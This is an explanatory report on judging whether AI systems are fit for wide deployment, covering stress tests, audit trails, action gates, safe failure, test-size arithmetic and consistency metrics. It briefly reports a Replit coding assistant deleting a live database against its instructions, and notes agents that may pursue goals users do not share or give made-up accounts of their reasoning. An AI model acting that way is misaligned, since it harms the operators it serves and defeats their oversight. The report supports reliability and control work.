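# Judging whether an AI system is fit to run at scale: stress tests, audit, limits and safe failure

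## What is being judged, and where the four criteria come from

Organisations usually try an AI system in a pilot, on a limited number of users or cases, before someone decides whether it may serve everyone. A bank faces this decision over a model that scores loan applications, an airline over a chat assistant that can rebook flights, and a taxi company over a driverless car. A good pilot helps, but wide use brings in people, requests and breakdowns that the pilot did not contain. A mistake too rare to show up among a few hundred cases can also occur every day among millions. Four questions bear on the decision: does the system behave predictably when conditions turn bad, can others check what it did, can the organisation limit its actions, and does it fail without serious harm?

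### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

The easiest figure to get from a pilot is average accuracy, the share of cases that the system got right. Suppose an airline tries two assistants and each handles 90% of requests correctly. Assistant A fails on every booking for more than one passenger, which is a tenth of the traffic, and gets everything else right. Assistant B fails on one request in ten at random, so a request that worked on Monday may fail on Tuesday. At 10,000 requests a day, each makes 1,000 mistakes. But the airline can send the group bookings to its staff and let assistant A handle the other 9,000 requests without error. To find assistant B's mistakes, it would have to check all 10,000 answers.

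Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this point about agents, AI systems that use software tools to take actions over several steps. They add that an average ignores how serious each mistake is, so a badly formatted reply and a deleted file both count as one failure.

The average also depends on the mix of cases. If group bookings rise to 30% of traffic in the holiday season, assistant A's accuracy drops to 70%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by accepting more errors on rare cases. Those cases may become common when a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients installs an imaging system trained on a university hospital's data, and the error rate then rises.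 So assistant A is the safer choice only while the airline knows which cases it gets wrong and can recognise them as they arrive.

All this rests on the difference between capability and reliability. Capability is what a system can do, and reliability is how dependably it does it within its operating envelope, meaning the stated users, inputs, tools, loads and conditions for which someone makes a claim about the system. A system can be highly capable but unreliable, or less capable but very reliable inside a narrow envelope. The distinction would stop mattering for a system so capable that it never failed under any condition, because it would also be perfectly consistent. Short of that limit, capability can improve without much improvement in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of rapid gains in capability.

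How much the difference matters depends on who acts on the output. If airline staff read every proposed rebooking before it takes effect, they catch many of assistant B's random errors, though checking takes time. If the assistant rebooks passengers by itself, each error reaches a passenger, so a 90% score that is acceptable with staff review can be unacceptable without it.

### The system and the model inside it

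A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The deployed AI system is the model together with its data, software, tools, permissions, operators and users, as it runs in real use. The airline puts this whole system into service, so someone has to judge all of it.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example of why the boundary matters. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it and does the wrong thing to the machine. If each part is tested separately, none appears to have failed. The search tool found a real document, the model described it fluently, and the technician followed instructions.

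The system being judged also includes the permissions the model is given. In 2025 an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it. A more obedient model might not have done this, but an account without permission to delete would have protected the database whatever the model did.

A test result is therefore evidence about the one configuration that was tested. Pan and colleagues hold that whenever the operator changes a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, someone must document the change and retest the parts it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply. A buyer who has only a model's published scores has evidence about one component of the system, tested in someone else's configuration.

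### The four criteria

A system is predictable under stress if its behaviour stays the same, or gets worse in ways the organisation expected, when requests vary, tools break or load rises. The measurable properties include consistency (how far repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome), robustness (how far performance holds when wording, data formats, tools or load change), and whether the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The airline could test, for example, whether the assistant still finishes the task, or fails in a way the airline has already listed, when the booking database takes thirty seconds to answer instead of the usual one.

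Auditability means that a person who neither built nor runs the system can establish what it did. This requires an audit trail, a protected record complete enough to reconstruct the system's actions and the authority behind them. The model's own account of its reasons is a poor substitute because, as Pan and colleagues warn, a fluent chain of reasoning can be made up after the fact. The assistant here meets this criterion if an outside reviewer can take one refund from last March and work out what the assistant read, which tools it used and who had authorised the payment.

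Limits on action are restrictions that hold whatever the model proposes. A prompt instruction to refund no more than €200 is guidance that the model may fail to follow. An action gate is software outside the model that checks each proposed action and can block it. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like an untrusted account's. To test the limit, the airline can have the assistant request a €5,000 refund and see whether the payment system refuses it.

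Safe failure means that the system stops without serious harm when it cannot continue as intended. Its safe state is the condition it should fall back to. For the airline assistant, this might be the original booking, still valid, with a member of staff taking over. The airline could test whether the passenger still has a seat if the connection breaks after the assistant has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one. Safe failure is harder for a driverless car, because stopping in a traffic lane may itself cause a collision.

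The four criteria depend on one another. A ceiling on refunds is credible only if the records show that the payment system turned down requests above it. If the log contains no refusals, a reader cannot tell whether the ceiling works or no request ever exceeded it. Pan and colleagues state the general rule that controls support a claim about reliability only when records show how the system operated and whether each control worked. Limits can also cause failures. A gate that blocks the second half of a rebooking leaves the passenger with no ticket, unless the designers planned for a halt at that point.

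Handover, in which the system declines to act and passes the case to a person or a simpler process, is safe only if someone can receive it. Suppose assistant A hands over its 1,000 group bookings a day and each takes a member of staff 15 minutes. That is 250 hours a day, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. If a fault raises handovers to 4,000 a day, the airline needs 125 people that same afternoon.

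### Where the criteria come from

Engineers in older industries worked out most of this before anyone applied it to language models. Their general method is functional safety assessment. As the National Academies describes it, engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, design safeguards and write safety requirements. They then build the system and check that it meets its specification (verification) and serves its safety purpose in the intended setting (validation). Once it is in service, they monitor it and document every change. They often set out the argument for its safety in a safety case, a document that gives the evidence for each safety claim and the reasoning that connects the two.

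IEC 61508, one of the foundations of this practice, sets basic safety requirements for electronic and programmable equipment. The National Academies note that standards bodies have often expanded such requirements to suit particular fields, as with ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aviation software.

Rabanser and colleagues collected examples of how each industry has put the criteria into practice. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, so that engineers can predict how it will respond. It also has manufacturers test sensors under extreme temperature, turbulence and vibration, and its target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for reactor computers and has modelled thousands of ways a reactor might fail.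 The clearest precedent for the action gate comes from process control, the automatic running of chemical plants and the like. Plants commonly have a separate safety system that shuts the process down when pressure or temperature passes a limit, regardless of what the main controller commands.

The method is harder to apply to machine learning, however. Engineers can check a conventional controller's code against a written specification. For a learned component, the training data serve as the specification, and no data set covers every combination of inputs. Methods for mathematically proving a network's properties do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. Testing can also mislead. For example, researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background.

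Safety engineers would like a detector that notices when an AI system has left its operating envelope and makes it refuse to operate, but if the detector also uses machine learning, it makes errors too. In open settings such as roads and hospitals, new kinds of vehicle or disease also appear inside the envelope. The older industries' questions therefore carry over to AI more easily than their guarantees. The National Academies concluded that, despite progress in guidance, machine learning in safety-critical systems still needs new standards, regulations and testing methods.

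### Other ways of dividing the subject

The four criteria used here are a working choice, and others divide the subject differently. Rabanser and colleagues, who call their scheme "one of many possible framings", also use four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Three of those fall under what this report calls predictability under stress. Their "predictability" is narrower, covering only whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and by "safety" they mean that the severity of failures stays within bounds. They measure how an agent behaves under ordinary variation and accidental faults, so they leave out deliberate attacks. They also have no separate dimension for whether an outsider can audit the agent or whether something outside the model can stop it.

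Pan and colleagues keep those four dimensions and add two for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Governability is whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time. These additions bring their list close to the four criteria, though governability covers both auditability and limits on action.

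The reasons for keeping audit and limits separate are practical. Different people do the work, and a system can pass on one and fail on the other, for example by keeping a perfect log of a payment it was not authorised to make. The drawback of grouping properties under four criteria is that predictability covers several of them, and a good result on one can hide a bad result on another, so each needs its own measurement.

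No version of the list covers everything a decision-maker should want to know. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated (its confidence matches its success rate) while pursuing goals its user does not share. They also warn against deploying an agent on the basis of good reliability scores alone.

### Where the criteria are written down

Two public texts come closest to stating the criteria. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of them, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023 and is now revising it. Under Measure 2.6 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".

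The *Measure* chapter of NIST's companion playbook turns this into tasks. It advises organisations to stress-test the system under likely problems such as high load and changing data, push it beyond its known limitations, and recreate the conditions of past incidents and near misses. They should then document the range of conditions under which they have shown that it fails safely. The same entry advises them to record whether they built in traceability and whether independent third parties can audit the system. It contains much less about restricting what an agent may do.

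NIST sets no pass mark. Each organisation chooses its own risk tolerance, so two organisations could follow Measure 2.6 faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same system. The methods are also unsettled. NIST (2026) describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed systems as still at an early stage, and Pan and colleagues note that NIST has released a draft method for designing evaluations. Some industries have their own guidance, such as SR 26-2 for US banks.

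Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design these systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also make them "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or around it, and protect them against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require such plans. It sets no numerical threshold for "as resilient as possible" and leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings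 in these provisions.

Providers do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The legislators said that late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. For a system already in use on the relevant date, the duties generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by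 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

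## Stating the claim and working out how much testing it needs

Neither NIST's framework nor the EU's AI Act sets a maximum failure rate, so an organisation has to choose its own and then test whether its system meets it. In a hypothetical example, an online shop wants an AI agent to read customers' refund requests, look up their orders, decide whether refunds are due and pay them. The shop receives 40,000 requests a month, and a pilot on 300 of them went well. The shop first has to state a specific claim about the agent, because "the agent is reliable" is too vague to test.

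### The parts of a claim

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs three things: an operating envelope, a definition of failure, and evidence.

The envelope for the refund agent might cover customers who write in English or Spanish about orders from the past year worth up to €500, with the current order database and payment tool, at no more than 200 requests an hour. Pan and colleagues also want it to include the changes the operator expects and any hostile conditions. The shop therefore has to decide whether its claim covers customers who try to trick the agent, since they will write in even if the claim excludes them.

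The definition of failure has to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. Pan and colleagues list policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. Suppose the agent opens three strangers' records while looking for an order, then pays the right customer the right amount. A test that checks only the payment would count this as a success. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. That is hard to apply because, as they warn, a model can make up its stated reasoning afterwards. The shop will do better to define unacceptable processes by what it can observe, such as which records the agent opened and which tools it called.

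Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. This is sensible, but under this rule an agent that hands over all 40,000 requests never fails, so the claim also needs a limit on handovers.

The evidence consists of tests before release and monitoring afterwards, renewed whenever the system changes.

### How bad, and how often

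The shop sorts failures by severity. A clumsy reply is minor. A refund of the wrong amount to the right customer is moderate, because the shop can correct it. A failure is severe if the agent sends money to the wrong person or discloses another customer's data. The shop will tolerate one severe failure per 10,000 requests, which is 4 a month.

It could instead have combined everything into one figure, such as the simple measure of risk given by Pan and colleagues, which multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity. But a €1 mistake in 1 request in 100 and a €1,000 mistake in 1 request in 100,000 both come to one cent per request, and a few hundred test cases would reveal only the €1 mistake. Pan and colleagues add that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A short test will usually miss the catastrophic ones, making the average too low. A separate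 limit for each class avoids this.

The tolerated rate can come from a human baseline. If the shop's staff make a severe mistake about twice in 10,000 requests, the shop might ask the agent to make half as many. Such baselines are less certain than they look. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 rates for American drivers, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the true figures may be nearer 103 injuries and 382 crashes. The shop's own count likewise misses staff mistakes that no customer noticed. Baselines also change over time. The death rate for American drivers was 1.73 in 1994.

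Sometimes the law supplies the acceptable failure rate. In commercial aviation, catastrophic failures must be "so unlikely that they are not anticipated to occur" in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, show how this wording leads to aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aircraft of one modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so a much higher rate would make such a failure likely at some point. Few legal duties can be converted into a rate so directly. The shop's duty to keep customers' data confidential makes a disclosure serious, but it doesn't specify how many disclosures are acceptable.

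The shop can also start from the cost of harm. If a misdirected refund costs €300 to put right, four a month cost €1,200, which the shop can compare with its savings on wages. This works less well for deaths, because the public may not accept the trade-off. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, on driverless cars that would cause a tenth of Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths: "A ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough." They conclude that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a hundredfold improvement on the American death rate would mean about 2.7 deaths per billion hours, close to the aviation standard. The target is disputable, though, because driverless taxis already carry the public and no one has shown that they meet it.

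### NIST's draft procedure

In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for turning such a claim into an evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), and took comments on it until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework applies to everything from statistical models to agents.

The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, sets out:

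1. **Articulate and organise.** The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. The shop wants to know whether the agent can pay refunds without staff approval.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and builds the tests. The shop might choose the rate of severe failures and build a copy of its order and payment systems in which to measure it.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests. In NIST's vocabulary, a set of Events and Tools produces data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.
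4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the decision. The shop would ask, for instance, which kinds of customer the test left out.

There is no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, says the draft warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. A supplier who tunes an agent to a well-known benchmark may raise its score without making it any better at handling refunds. Marks would ask four questions about any evaluation, including a supplier's: what was it meant to find out, why did it use these measurements, which assumptions affected the results, and what did it leave untested?

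NIST acknowledged in a 2025 outline for a standard on the same subject that some characteristics may be "testable in theory but infeasible to address in practice". A very low failure rate is often impractical to test, and you can work out when with simple arithmetic.

### How many clean cases are enough

Let p be the true rate of severe failures. The chance that one request goes through without a severe failure is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent requests all do is (1 − p)^n. The shop wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse. It therefore makes n so large that an agent that bad would get through the whole test cleanly only 5% of the time:

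(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. The refund agent therefore needs about 30,000 clean cases, or roughly three weeks of the shop's traffic. The pilot's 300 clean requests rule out only severe failure rates above about 1 in 100, and a rate of 1 in 100 would mean 400 severe failures a month.

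The 5% makes this a test at 95% confidence. That figure describes how the method performs on bad agents, not the probability that this particular agent meets the limit. The shop needs about 46,000 clean cases for 99% confidence and about 7,000 for 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock report the car industry sometimes uses for components.

If the agent fails once during the test, it may still meet the limit, but the shop needs more cases to show it. The calculation now adds up the chances of seeing no failures, one failure, and so on up to the number allowed, and sets the total to 0.05. The price of allowing no failures at all is that many good agents will not pass:

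| Severe failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 47,000 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 97% | 39% |

An agent with half the failure rate the shop tolerates would therefore fail the 30,000-case test nearly four times out of five. To pass reliably, an agent needs a failure rate far below the limit.

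The shop also has to pick its row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for 30,000 cases, sees one failure, extends the test to 47,000, sees a second and extends again to 63,000. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has three chances to pass, so it passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

### When 30,000 cases count for less

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that they resemble real traffic. Test sets often break the first assumption because similar cases are easy to produce. Suppose the shop's testers write 300 requests and have a language model reword each one 100 times, making 30,000 cases. If the agent's success depends entirely on the situation each request describes, the shop has really tested only 300 cases and can rule out only rates above 1 in 100.

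The effective number of cases usually lies between these extremes. Survey statisticians calculate it by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each case and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 versions and a ρ of only 0.1, the 30,000 cases are worth about 2,750 independent ones, and the shop can support a limit of about 1 in 900 on the rate of severe failures. A test with no severe failures gives no information about ρ for such failures, so the shop has to estimate it from milder mistakes or assume the worst, a ρ of 1.

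Unrepresentative test cases can be even more misleading. Imagine that 2% of requests come from households where two customers share a name and address, and that the agent pays the wrong one in 1 of every 200 such requests. Those households alone would bring the overall error rate to the tolerated limit of 1 in 10,000. A million error-free test cases from other households would not reveal the problem. If the shop suspects the weakness, 600 requests from such households will test it as well as 30,000 from the general traffic. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the conditions where failure is likely or costly, since random testing seldom reaches them. The results then describe only those conditions, so the shop has to weight them by how common the conditions are before it can state an overall error rate.

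Two further assumptions are that the checking catches every failure and that the developers have not tuned the agent on the test cases. If the checking misses a fifth of the severe failures, 30,000 clean cases support a limit of only 1 in 8,000. If the developers fix every failure and run the same 30,000 cases again, a clean result shows only that they fixed those cases. NIST launched an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data hidden for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

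Software agents are cheaper to test than cars on a public road. The shop can run 30,000 requests in a copy of its own systems, where it knows who should receive each refund, and check the payments automatically.

### The same sum for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock's study is the classic statement of the problem. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, and they put the question in three ways:

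| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

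The top row uses the 3/p rule again, with p equal to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The mileage in the middle row is much higher because estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. The mileage in the bottom row grows as the gap between the cars and human drivers narrows. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and designing regulation to change as evidence came in.

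RAND's fleet of 100 was larger than any it knew of in 2016, but that comparison is out of date. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, September 2026) reported that the driverless-taxi company Waymo had reached 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo adds about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace it covers RAND's 275 million in under a year and a half.

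There is now plenty of evidence on crashes and injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's own claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%.

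These figures also imply a human baseline of roughly 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles, about five times the national figure of 77 injuries that Kalra and Paddock used. Against 77, Waymo's rate of about 68 would look like a small improvement. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, and because one figure counts injury crashes while the other counts injuries. But it shows how much the "82% reduction" depends on the baseline, and why the baseline has to match the operating envelope.

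The evidence on deaths is much thinner. The 271 million miles would roughly meet the requirement in the top row of the table if none of them had involved a death, but injury totals can't establish that. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. At its present pace, Waymo would need more than 50 years to show a 20% improvement. Waymo also changed its software over those miles, so not all of them are evidence about the cars now on the road. It collected most of this evidence while carrying the public, too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

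### Counts, exposure and error bars

A count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use the count covers. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with disengagements, the occasions on which a test car leaves autonomous mode. Companies testing in California have to report them along with their mileage. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox, a smaller competitor, reported 58. Waymo's count was about four times higher, but its cars drove far more miles. Its rate was 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, while Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times higher.

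The right unit of exposure depends on the question. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car can still hit a pedestrian, so all the miles count when measuring the danger to other people. Counting the empty miles when measuring the danger to passengers would make the rate look about half what it is. The shop also has to choose a unit. It sets its limit per request, but only some requests end in a payment, so a limit per payment would be a different claim.

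Pan and colleagues then asked whether the companies were improving. For each company, they fitted a model in which the rate of disengagements per mile changes by a constant percentage every month. Waymo's estimated slope was −0.021 (standard error 0.011), a fall of about 2% a month. The slope is nearly twice its standard error, which looks like weak evidence of progress.

That standard error comes from the Poisson model, the usual one for counts of rare events. The model assumes that events occur independently, which determines how much the monthly counts should vary around the expected number. Waymo's counts had about twice the variance expected under the model. This can happen when events cluster, for example because a new route or a faulty software version causes many at once. Pan and colleagues corrected the standard error by multiplying it by the square root of 2.03, which gave 0.016.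 The 95% range for the slope then runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%, so the data are consistent with no trend. Two other companies, Cruise and Pony AI, still showed clear improvement after the same correction, with falls of about 7% and 14% a month.

This doesn't show that Waymo failed to improve. It started with the lowest rate of the four, and the study covers two years long past. Pan and colleagues conclude only that Waymo should have kept monitoring rather than reporting progress. They also note that disengagements are a poor measure of danger, because they leave out every hazard in which nobody took over. The refund agent's monthly counts will also vary by chance. If its true rate is exactly 4 severe failures a month, about one month in nine will have seven or more and about one in eleven will have one or none, even without any clustering. A manager who reads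 each month's count as a trend will mostly be reacting to this variation.

### What testing before release leaves open

The shop can run enough tests to support its limit. A limit of 1 in a million would need 3 million clean cases, which is more than six years of its traffic. For the aviation standard of one failure per billion hours, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take about 115,000 years. They also give a rule of thumb that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information about the system, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. By the same reasoning, a refund agent that passes its 30,000 cases has about an even chance of a severe failure in its first three weeks of full service.

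Aircraft makers need less testing because they know a great deal about the system before they test it. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if the design and its verification give engineers 95% confidence that a system contains no dangerous faults, n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more. They doubt that this applies to systems built on machine learning, because the behaviour of such systems comes from training and nobody understands it well enough to justify the initial confidence.

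An organisation can seldom rule out rare severe failures before release, so it has to limit the harm they can cause as well as how often they happen. The shop's test gives evidence only about their frequency. If the payment system blocks refunds to any account except the one that paid for the order, most misdirected refunds cannot go through, however often the agent proposes them.

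## Repeating and rewording tasks

The shop's 30,000-case test measures the rate of severe failures. Because it runs each request only once, it can't show whether the agent fails every time on certain requests, as the airline's assistant A did, or now and then on any request, as assistant B did. To find out, an organisation runs the same task several times, and then gives the system the same task in different words.

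### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it calculates a score for every possible token, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same output.

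In practice it often doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues trace this to rounding, to the scheduling of calculations on the chip and to the load on the provider's servers. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The chips that run a language model split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary. Providers also process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the chip divides the work.

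These differences are tiny, and they change which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. An agent may search for fares in one run and open the booking in another, receive different information, and reach a different result.

Some variation comes from sources other than arithmetic. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally don't let users set the temperature, so their outputs stay partly random. Web pages can change between runs. If a language model plays the customer in a test, the customer's replies vary too. Testers who see two different results should check whether the agent faced the same situation both times.

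### Two ways to count repeated runs

Suppose testers run a task k times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency, which is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For a set of tasks, testers calculate each measure task by task and take the average.

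The airline's assistants both succeed 90% of the time, but they differ on everything else:

| | Assistant A: nine tasks in ten always succeed, one always fails | Assistant B: every task succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass@8 | 0.90 | almost 1 |
| Pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest. For example, a programmer can ask an agent for eight versions of a function, test each one and keep one that passes. The airline can't rebook a passenger eight times and keep the best attempt, so its relevant measure is pass^8, the chance that eight passengers with the same request all get the right treatment. With assistant B, at least one of the eight gets the wrong treatment 57% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a company whose agent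 approves a refund for one customer and denies it to another in the same position risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit.

Random failures have the advantage that trying again can fix them, which never works for assistant A. If the airline can detect a failure before it does any harm, it can have assistant B try again, which raises B's success rate from 90% to 99%.

Real systems fall somewhere between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a standard set of customer service test tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

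Testers need enough runs of each task, because too few make an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for outcome consistency. With five runs per task it would average 0.20, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes agree by luck. Assistant B would average 0.71 instead of 0.64.

Like rewordings, repeated runs can't replace new cases. The shop might run a few hundred requests eight times each to learn how its agent fails, but it still needs the 30,000 different requests to learn how often the agent fails.

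### Fifteen models, twelve measurements

The fullest study of repeated and reworded tasks is the one by Rabanser and colleagues. Their 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which released them between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. A program compares the agent's answer with the correct one. People typically get more than 90% right.
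- The airline part of τ-bench has the agent talk to a simulated customer who wants, say, to change a flight. The agent has to follow the airline's written policy, and it succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 tasks, because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24.

The researchers planned five runs of every task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They used GPT-4o to write five rewordings of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, or changed data formats, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber". After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used GPT-4o to check the run records for broken rules.

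From all this they calculated twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, publishes the scores. The table lists the scores for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The GAIA column comes from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the other column comes from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

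| Metric | Calculation | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Consistency of actions | Similarity between runs in the mix of action types | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Consistency of order | 1 minus the share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Consistency of resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and the like | 0.61 | 0.84 |
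| Robustness to faults | Success with faults ÷ normal success, at most 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | Success with changed formats ÷ normal success, at most 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | Success with rewordings ÷ normal success, at most 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | Chance that a success had higher stated confidence than a failure | 0.76 | 0.72 |
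| Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and result | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of runs with no broken rule | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of rule-breaking runs (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and Brier scores. GPT-5.5 gets 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench. The researchers leave out compliance and harm because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

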